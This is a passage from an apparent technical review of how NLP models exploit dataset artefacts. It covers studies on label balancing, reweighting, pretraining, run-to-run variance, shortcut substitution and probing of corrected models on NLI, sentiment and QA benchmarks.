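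A tiny imbalance in a very common word might not affect a model. To test this, Gardner and colleagues gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are very unnatural. The experiment measures the effect of a word on its own, which may differ from its effect in a full sentence pair.

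They also prove, under independence assumptions that they call very strong, that the edited examples will be unbiased if, for each word, the edits change the label half the time. If workers edited the 500 invented pairs with "not", kept the word and changed the label of half the contradictions and half the entailments, there would be 250 of each. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes was 43%, and almost all words passed the test. In a set of edited film reviews, the label always changed, and the words were about as predictive as before, but in the opposite direction. The correlations in the original and edited reviews therefore cancel out when a model trains on both.

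### Why a predictive word need not make a model fragile

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats harmless and harmful correlations alike. The paper uses a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, and the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
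|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't alter a sentence's sentiment, and other reviewers may prefer sushi. A model that relies on this correlation is likely to fail on their reviews. "Amazing" also predicts the label, but it will keep doing so unless its meaning changes. Both words violate the strict standard, but only relying on "pizza" is likely to cause errors.

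Meeting the standard would also require very odd text. Suppose a tenth of the positive sentences and a tenth of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Negation then doesn't predict the label, but 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive. Half of all sentences would need a negation to make the adjectives uninformative too. Even then, removing a negation or changing an adjective would reverse the sentiment, so a model should still pay attention to both. Eisenstein concludes that word counts cannot establish which correlations are dangerous, and that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

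Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to the methods themselves. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

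A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it eliminates many contradictions, but a low probability of sufficiency, because adding it to a sentence doesn't always produce a contradiction.

Balancing labels works differently for irrelevant features than for features a model often needs. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature. They trained RoBERTa-large either only on pairs with the marks or only on pairs without them, with the labels balanced. Each model did about equally well on both kinds of pair. They repeated the experiment with word overlap, which is often necessary for entailment. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap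 had not predicted the label in its training data. For example, recognising that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge that a model rarely learns from high-overlap pairs. For features like overlap, a model needs enough examples of each construction as well as equal numbers of each label.

According to the same paper, low scores on HANS, the challenge set behind many of the results for balancing, partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as some passives. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments right but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MultiNLI. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%.

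There is also direct evidence that a model may not use an available clue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a model could label correctly without the context and edited the context so that the label changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the context and override the clue. However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, finds that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

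### Balancing words but not their combinations

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the strict standard for the sake of argument and ask where it leads. Their example is a sentiment dataset of four phrases:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a sentiment dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can label all four phrases correctly by learning that "not" reverses the word after it, or by memorising the phrases. A model that memorises them would label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

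Balancing word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset, because the pairs carry all the information, and "very good" and the other three phrases would each have to appear equally often with both labels. Adding longer texts moves the problem to longer phrases. For example, adding "not very good" as a negative example helps to balance "very good", but then the three-word phrase predicts the label. If the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words makes each complete text appear equally often with every label.

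This proof holds for any model, but it concerns an extreme that nobody aims for in practice. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful stopping point exists between too little balancing and too much, and they acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

Their evidence that balancing fails in practice is weaker. They describe an arms race in which researchers filter datasets more aggressively and larger models soon solve them. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%, and on WinoGrande it rose from 79% to 90%. They attribute these gains to models finding subtler correlations, but the models may also have become better at the tasks.

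Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing is undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete. Someone who asks who the US president is usually means the current one, although the answer would be different in a conversation about *The West Wing*. An elephant is usually taller than a zebra, although exceptions are possible. Balancing the data to remove such regularities would keep a model from learning useful defaults. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should be discouraged from learning.

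They suggest three alternatives:

- **Richer context.** Training data should include more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. In practice this would often mean adding counter-pattern examples, so it is closer to balancing than it sounds.
- **Abstention.** A model that must always choose a label has a reason to use a weak clue when the text is unclear. A RoBERTa-large sentiment model was 99.99% confident that a sentence was positive when the writer had only said that a film was surprisingly different from what they expected. A model that could decline to answer or ask for more information might rely less on words like "great".
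- **Less fine-tuning on large datasets.** A model that sees only a few examples of a task, or none, has less opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. Researchers could then put their effort into large test sets. The model may still have learned spurious correlations in pretraining, and a small set of examples can contain its own.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested how far balancing single words can go. They searched for a weight q_i for each training example so that, for every word w and each of the K labels y,

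$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[w \in x_i,\; y_i = y]}{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[w \in x_i]} = \frac{1}{K}$$

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Thousands of such constraints conflict, so the method minimises the sum of the squared deviations. It covered every word that occurs at least 100 times, apart from a few that never appear with one of the labels. The table gives the average gap between the labels' weighted shares and an even distribution. The last column covers 200 randomly chosen word pairs, which the method did not try to balance:

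| Dataset | Words balanced | Gap for words, before / after | Gap for word pairs, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 / 0.040 | 0.059 / 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 / 0.012 | 0.134 / 0.173 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 4,386 | 0.154 / 0.047 | 0.215 / 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 / 0.084 | – |

On MultiNLI, where the words were already close to balanced, the method made things worse. On the other three datasets, it made single words more balanced but word pairs less balanced. The invented dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose "not open" occurs in ten contradictions and ten entailments. Balancing "not" means counting each entailment that contains it four times, so "not open" then counts as 40 entailments and ten contradictions. The pair used to be uninformative, but it now points to entailment 80% of the time.

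Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted datasets, leaving out MultiNLI. They took the test examples that contain the most predictive words, 50 for each label, and compared accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with another label. A permutation test gave the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model's errors were spread at random. Over three runs for each dataset, the p-values changed as follows:

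| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Quora Question Pairs | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

The evidence of bias weakened but remained overwhelming on SNLI and Quora. Pretraining cannot be the only cause of the bias, because recurrent networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets.

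These results show that some bias remained, but not how much, because a p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as the size of the gap. On SNLI, the weights also removed less than a third of the average imbalance, so the model never trained on data with balanced words. On QNLI, where balancing was most successful, the fine-tuned models no longer showed significant bias, although the evidence of bias was mixed even before balancing.

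Serrano and colleagues suggest that giving a few unusual examples large weights still leaves a model with less variety to learn from, and that some of these examples are of poor quality. They conclude that changing the distribution of existing data may not be enough. New examples would add the missing variety, so the experiment is stronger evidence against reweighting than against balancing in general.

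### What pretrained models learn from rare examples

If balancing the data has limits, a better starting model might make more of the counter-pattern examples already there. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), models fine-tuned in the ordinary way had these accuracies:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS, Quora part |
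|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, a larger model and more pretraining text both help, and using RoBERTa-large improves results more than most of the special losses did with BERT. Pretraining hardly helps on PAWS.

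Tu and colleagues attribute the gains on HANS to better learning from rare examples. By their count, MultiNLI has 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently. To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailments with the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had little effect. Since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, the models must also have been learning from pairs with only partial overlap.

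Rare examples also take longer to learn. During fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when ordinary validation accuracy peaks may therefore be too early, as the focal loss experiments also showed.

Models need more examples to learn PAWS than Quora offers. Quora has only 247 non-paraphrases whose two sentences contain the same words, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but reaching 90% on PAWS was difficult even with nearly 12,000 PAWS examples.

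Multi-task learning, which here means training one model on several datasets at once, helped where counter-pattern examples were scarcest. Adding NLI datasets to the Quora training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%. The gain depended on the few counter-pattern examples in Quora itself. Removing 228 of them lowered BERT's accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when the researchers removed 228 examples at random. On HANS, the corresponding method raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa.

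Balancing may still be necessary despite this evidence. Tu and colleagues stress that pretraining and multi-task learning don't let models extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data, and they recommend collecting more diverse examples.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, are more pessimistic about pretraining as a cure for dataset bias. For logistic regression, they prove that fine-tuning from initial weights w_init leads to

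$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies along directions in which those data never vary. In the invented dataset, some hypotheses contain "not" and others don't, so such a model would learn the same weight for "not" however it was pretrained. Pretraining can affect only how the model handles kinds of input absent from the fine-tuning data.

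Their experiments with image models are consistent with this. Pretrained models did better than others on pictures that were upside down or had an unfamiliar tint. But when a tint predicted the label in training and not in the test, the pretrained models were no more robust than expected from their ordinary accuracy.

The two sets of results can be reconciled, partly because they measure robustness differently. Tu and colleagues report plain accuracy on HANS, which mostly rises with accuracy on MultiNLI, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only robustness beyond what higher ordinary accuracy would predict. The theorem also assumes a linear model, for which the data determine a single best set of predictions on familiar kinds of input. A deep network can fit rare examples either by memorising them or by learning a rule, and pretraining may influence which it does.

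### What defenders of balancing can answer

Defenders of balancing have several replies to the sceptical case because its evidence is limited. The proofs assume idealised data or simple models, so they don't establish what a fine-tuned network will learn. The experiments do test networks, but they mostly cover BERT-era models and particular ways of balancing.

Balancing every combination doesn't have to remove the signal if a task has two inputs. If each hypothesis appears under different labels, as in the pairs that Román Jaimes produced, no combination of words in the hypothesis predicts the label, but the hypothesis's relationship to the premise still does. However, the rewritten premises may contain new clues, and this approach can't be used for a task with a single text, such as sentiment analysis.

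Another is to balance more than single words. The filter built by Wu and colleagues, including Gardner, also covers word pairs, so it can catch some of the imbalances that reweighting single words would create. With this filter, BERT's average accuracy on a broad collection of adversarial NLI tests rose by up to 4.2 points. Selecting examples can have a similar effect without a list of features. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer predictive words among the "ambiguous" SNLI examples from *Dataset Cartography* than in a random sample of the same size.

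A third reply is to accept Eisenstein's point and balance only the patterns a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this in *UNMASK*. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, and a statistical test keeps those that predict a label. GPT-4o then removes each pattern from a sample of texts without changing the correct label. If this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, the classifier was using the pattern.

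Of ten patterns that predict the label in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated with one label. In two sentiment datasets, BERT appeared to use none of the 13 predictive words that the researchers could test. The sentiment test may have missed some reliance on these words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. Replacing "amazing" with another favourable word might leave the prediction unchanged even if the model relied on both.

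Balancing based on these patterns still improved the classifiers. A version of product of experts that also reweighted the groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. RoBERTa's smaller gain fits the view that better pretraining reduces the benefit of balancing.

The results on toxic comments don't fit that view. In CivilComments, mentions of some identity groups are correlated with the toxic label. After ordinary training, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, without using human labels for the groups, raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models.

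Pretraining and balancing may also work best together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model to recognise hair colour using 64 balanced photographs. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. Balancing 64 examples by hand is practical even when balancing a full dataset isn't. However, a comparable test on text would have to cover many more kinds of artefact than this one correlation.

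## Do the gains carry over, and is the artefact removed or replaced?

A model that scores higher on HANS after a correction may have learned more about inference, switched to another shortcut, or benefited from a lucky training run. Most reported gains were measured on one challenge set per artefact, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How much scores vary between training runs

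McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs had the same pretrained weights, data and settings. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the HANS pairs where the overlap assumption fails, the runs differed far more:

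| HANS non-entailments | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Unbroken run of words | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete phrase | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. Ordinary validation does not show which runs do well on these examples.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that handle rearranged words fairly well lie in a different basin of the loss surface from the runs that fail. Ordinary training can therefore find a better rule, but whether it does depends partly on chance. A correction tested with only one or two runs may look effective because those runs happened to end up in the better basin.

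A standard formula gives the number of runs a comparison needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use it for a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, each method needs

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{21\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Applied to HANS, with McCoy's standard deviation for rearranged words and the 2.6 points that Utama and colleagues reported for the whole set, this gives:

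| Score | σ | Gain to detect | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, rearranged non-entailments | 12 | 20 points | 8 |
| HANS, rearranged non-entailments | 12 | 10 points | 31 |
| HANS, rearranged non-entailments | 12 | 5 points | 121 |
| HANS, all pairs | 2.6 | 7 points | 3 |
| HANS, all pairs | 2.6 | 5 points | 6 |
| HANS, all pairs | 2.6 | 2 points | 36 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is very small, so when it gives three, four or five would be safer. The seven-point gain on the whole of HANS that several losses achieved with BERT is therefore credible after the five or six runs that careful studies use, but that is too few to rank methods that differ by two points.

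Larger models' scores also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with more than 20 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on their benchmark, a wider spread than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training method. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language-understanding tasks. On three especially variable tasks, the standard deviation was roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points, and no seed was consistently the best.

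### Whether better scores carry over to other tests

A real gain on one test may not carry over to others. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, for example, correcting for word overlap improved BERT's performance on HANS but reduced it on a test aimed at clues in the hypothesis.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked more generally whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. A plain correlation is misleading here, because a model that is better at the task tends to do better on everything. They therefore recorded accuracy at many points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve f that predicts accuracy on each outside test d from in-distribution accuracy. Then they correlated what the curves left unexplained:

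$$e^{d}_t = s^{d}_t - f^{d}(s^{\text{in}}_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

Here s is accuracy at step t. A positive ρ means that a model that does unexpectedly well on one test tends to do so on the other. Across seven outside tests and two families of models, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not grow with model size.

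The largest model in each family illustrates the problem. Both trained on SNLI, and guessing would score 50% on every test:

| Model | MultiNLI | SciTail | HANS | Adversarial NLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

Someone who tested only on SciTail, a set of science questions turned into NLI pairs, would choose OPT, and someone who tested only on HANS would choose OLMo2. Each model had only 128 training examples and no correction for artefacts, so this is evidence about the tests, not about the correction methods. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also reports low average correlations between datasets across pretraining checkpoints. These correlations were higher for larger models, so a single test may be a better guide for those.

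Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, did test correction methods, on question answering. They studied seven features of SQuAD that might help a model find an answer without understanding the question, such as a short distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question. They measured reliance on each feature as follows:

1. Calculate the feature for every test question, and split the questions into two groups at a threshold.
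2. Draw 800 questions from each group and score the model on them. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Take the low end of the better group's scores (the 2.5th percentile) and subtract the high end of the worse group's (the 97.5th). If the ranges overlap, the measured reliance is zero.

One group may simply contain harder questions, so they calculated the same gap for human annotators. It was considerable only for answer length.

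Mikula and colleagues then corrected BERT for six of the features, one at a time, and measured the effect on all seven and on three other question-answering datasets. Their resampling method duplicates examples from the rarer group until the two groups are equal. In the table, the third column covers the cases where each method reduced its target the most:

| Method | Reliance on the targeted feature | Average change in reliance on other features | Average change in F1 on other datasets |
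|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Fell every time | +0.38 | −0.45 |
| Learned mixin | Fell most on average, but not every time | +0.60 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | Did not fall every time | +0.31 | +2.33 |

The increases in reliance on other features are too small to establish much, because Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once, and resampling the test questions does not account for differences between training runs. The learned mixin's poor F1 may be partly due to its settings, which they chose using one feature and kept for the other five.

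Their more important finding is that accuracy on other datasets can improve while reliance on the targeted shortcut grows. Confidence regularisation meant to reduce reliance on word distance raised F1 by 7.5 points on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and by 2.8 points on average, but it also increased that reliance by 1.1 points.

This is probably because the datasets share artefacts. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on several of them and found that it also learned every one of its SQuAD shortcuts from at least one other dataset. Suppose a second NLI dataset has the same "not" pattern as the invented one, and 80% of its pairs follow the pattern. A model that gets 90% of those pairs and 60% of the counter-pattern pairs right would score 84%. A model that doesn't depend on "not" and gets 80% of both right would score 80%, so out-of-distribution accuracy would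 rank it below the model that relies on it.

Training on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, was the exception. It reduced reliance on every artefact that models relied on more than humans do. This is good evidence that adversarial data collection works, at least against artefacts in the dataset used to train the fooled model.

### When another artefact takes over

When a correction makes one clue less useful, learning another clue can reduce the model's loss more than before. Suppose that in the invented dataset the length of the hypothesis also points to the right label in 70% of pairs, independently of "not" once the label is known. In ordinary training, a model that already uses "not" can lower its loss by about 0.05 per pair by also learning the length clue. After reweighting has made "not" useless, learning the length clue lowers the loss by 0.08 per pair.

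Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six small tasks in which they knew the correct rule and had planted two artefacts. In one task, the model must recognise synonyms. The premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness", with "illness" replacing "sickness" in the hypothesis. The first artefact is a single word, with "like" replacing "hate" in some entailments and "love" replacing it in some non-entailments. The second is an opening phrase, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences for entailment and different for non-entailment.

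They corrected BERT for the first artefact only, as a developer would who didn't know about the second. They then measured how often its predictions agreed with each artefact when neither was related to the label. A model that ignores an artefact agrees with it 50% of the time. The results, averaged over five runs, include a task that requires common sense to resolve a pronoun and one that compares the first numbers of two lists:

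| Task | Training | Agreement with the known artefact | Agreement with the hidden artefact | Accuracy without artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 90.2 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| | Reweighting | 48.6 | 99.9 | 67.1 |
| | Product of experts | 49.5 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 41.8 | 82.5 | 66.6 |
| Pronouns | Ordinary | 92.4 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| | Reweighting | 47.4 | 100.0 | 51.1 |
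| | Product of experts | 47.7 | 100.0 | 50.6 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 68.3 | 65.2 | 49.8 |
| Comparing numbers | Ordinary | 98.6 | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| | Reweighting | 50.1 | 59.0 | 94.0 |
| | Product of experts | 50.2 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 52.5 | 58.7 | 85.5 |

On the synonym task, the reweighted model followed the hidden artefact almost every time, although a challenge set for the known artefact would make reweighting look completely successful. The model switched to the hidden artefact much less when comparing numbers, a task BERT could learn. BERT never learned to resolve the pronouns, so after reweighting the hidden artefact was the only useful clue left.

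When Ravichander and colleagues corrected for one artefact, reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the other in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it in three tasks and reduced it in three, so their conclusion that correction consistently increases this reliance holds only for the first two methods. They reached the same conclusions with DeBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model. Wrong labels in the training data increased the shift to the other artefact, especially when the researchers deleted the examples containing the known one.

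When they repeated the experiment with no hidden artefact, reweighting raised accuracy on comparing numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the pronouns stayed close to 50%. A correction can help a model use an ability within its reach, but it doesn't give the model an ability it lacks.

The planted artefacts are stronger and simpler than most natural ones, and real datasets contain many weak clues instead of one obvious alternative. The experiment therefore shows that a model can switch completely from one artefact to another unnoticed, but not how often this happens. The targeted artefact may also partly survive, as it did when Serrano and colleagues reweighted thousands of words. Reward models trained on preference data can likewise exchange one bias for another.

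### What corrected models still encode

Even when a model's answers no longer follow an artefact, the vector it computes for each input may still encode the artefact. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors, with the model held fixed, to predict a property such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The probe's accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe with enough training examples can sometimes memorise them or recover a property that the vectors barely express.

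Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, therefore measured compression as well. The idea is that a sender has to transmit the property of each example to a receiver who already has the vectors:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels without any help, at one bit each for a yes/no property.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
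3. They use the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the sender has transmitted every label.

For n examples and K possible labels, compression is the cost without a probe divided by the actual cost:

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Half of the 1,000 invented pairs contain "not", so transmitting whether each pair contains it takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If the probe reduces this to 250 bits, compression is 1,000/250 = 4. Compression is higher when the probe needs fewer examples to learn the property, so it measures how accessible the property is and not just whether it is there.

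In one of their tests, the probe had to detect whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. These are some of the results for BERT on MultiNLI, with five runs for each fine-tuned model:

| Model | Compression | Accuracy on rearranged HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
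| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow model | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes word overlap easier to detect, and every correction makes it easier still. Strengthening the correction by raising the exponent γ in the debiased focal loss also raised compression, a measure of how easily the overlap can be detected.

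Mendelson and Belinkov go further and argue that the better a correction works, the more accessible the artefact becomes. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that these losses do not remove the artefact from the representation. Across models, compression and improvement on the challenge sets were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. But each comparison had only six to eight models, so none of these correlations would be statistically significant individually. On SNLI, overlap was less accessible in two corrected models than in the ordinary one, yet both did better on HANS.

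This may be harmless. A model might need to detect high overlap to examine those pairs more carefully, and it needs to represent "not" to understand negation. Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater accessibility is "not necessarily a bad trait". Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, so they measured predictions instead.

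If an artefact remains easy to read from a model's vectors, fine-tuning the model on another dataset with the same artefact may quickly bring the shortcut back. In *UNMASK*, retraining only the last layer on balanced data changed worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by many points. Unbalanced data could presumably have the opposite effect. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't fine-tune their corrected models again, so for these losses the risk is plausible but untested. It matters much more for a model that other people will adapt than for one that stays as it is.

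### Changing the representation itself

If leftover information is a concern, training can act on the representation directly. The adversaries that try to hide the hypothesis's clues do this, though not reliably. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, use a contrastive loss instead, and choose the examples it compares so as to weaken artefacts:

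1. Train TinyBERT as the bias-only model, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong with a probability of at least 0.6 for the wrong label. These are likely counter-pattern examples.
2. For each training example, choose collected examples with the same label that resemble it least, and pull their vectors towards it.
3. Choose the example with a different label that TinyBERT represents most similarly, and push its vector away. Repeat this choice in every epoch, because the influence of each artefact changes during training.
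4. Add this loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary loss.

For the invented dataset, this would pull the vector for a contradiction with "not" towards those for contradictions without the word, and push it away from the vector for an entailment with "not". The word would then be less useful for telling the vectors apart.

| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | Compression, overlap | Compression, negation | MultiNLI | HANS |
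|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.29 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

Of the four corrections, only the contrastive method makes both artefacts less accessible than ordinary fine-tuning does, and it does so without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI. It does not remove them, however, since a probe could still detect full word overlap 85% of the time, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% by guessing.

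Lyu and colleagues' method leads product of experts by only one point on HANS, so its answers were not much better even though the artefacts were less accessible. The threshold of 0.6 happened to give the best HANS score of the five values tried. At 0.8, accuracy was 64.9%, about the same as with confidence regularisation. They did not test whether the shortcut is harder to relearn afterwards, which would be the main practical reason to prefer their method.

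### Predicting when a correction will help

Since an artefact can be present and do little harm, it would be useful to know in advance which ones need attention. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes to compare two linear probes, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. Each has a list of weights, w_c and w_s, that defines a direction in the model's representation. Their entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions:

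$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. If it is high, a model that moves along the task direction also moves along the shortcut direction.

The study is small. It covers two models with about a billion parameters each, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, three shortcuts and at most 10,000 training examples, and its main results come from one random seed. Two of the shortcuts are artificial additions to film-review sentences: capital letters for negative ones, and "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" at the start. The third is word overlap in MultiNLI. Singh made each shortcut agree with the label in 99% of the training examples and compared ordinary training with a method that penalises entanglement. These are the accuracies on test data without the correlation:

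| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | Entanglement penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |

The speaker prefix is easy to read from the models' representations, but its entanglement with the task was below 0.01 at the end of ordinary training, and the penalty did not help. With capital letters, entanglement was between 0.2 and 0.3, and the penalty raised accuracy by ten points. These results fit the proposal that entanglement predicts when a correction will help. The speaker prefix is also another example of an artefact that a model encodes without depending on it heavily.

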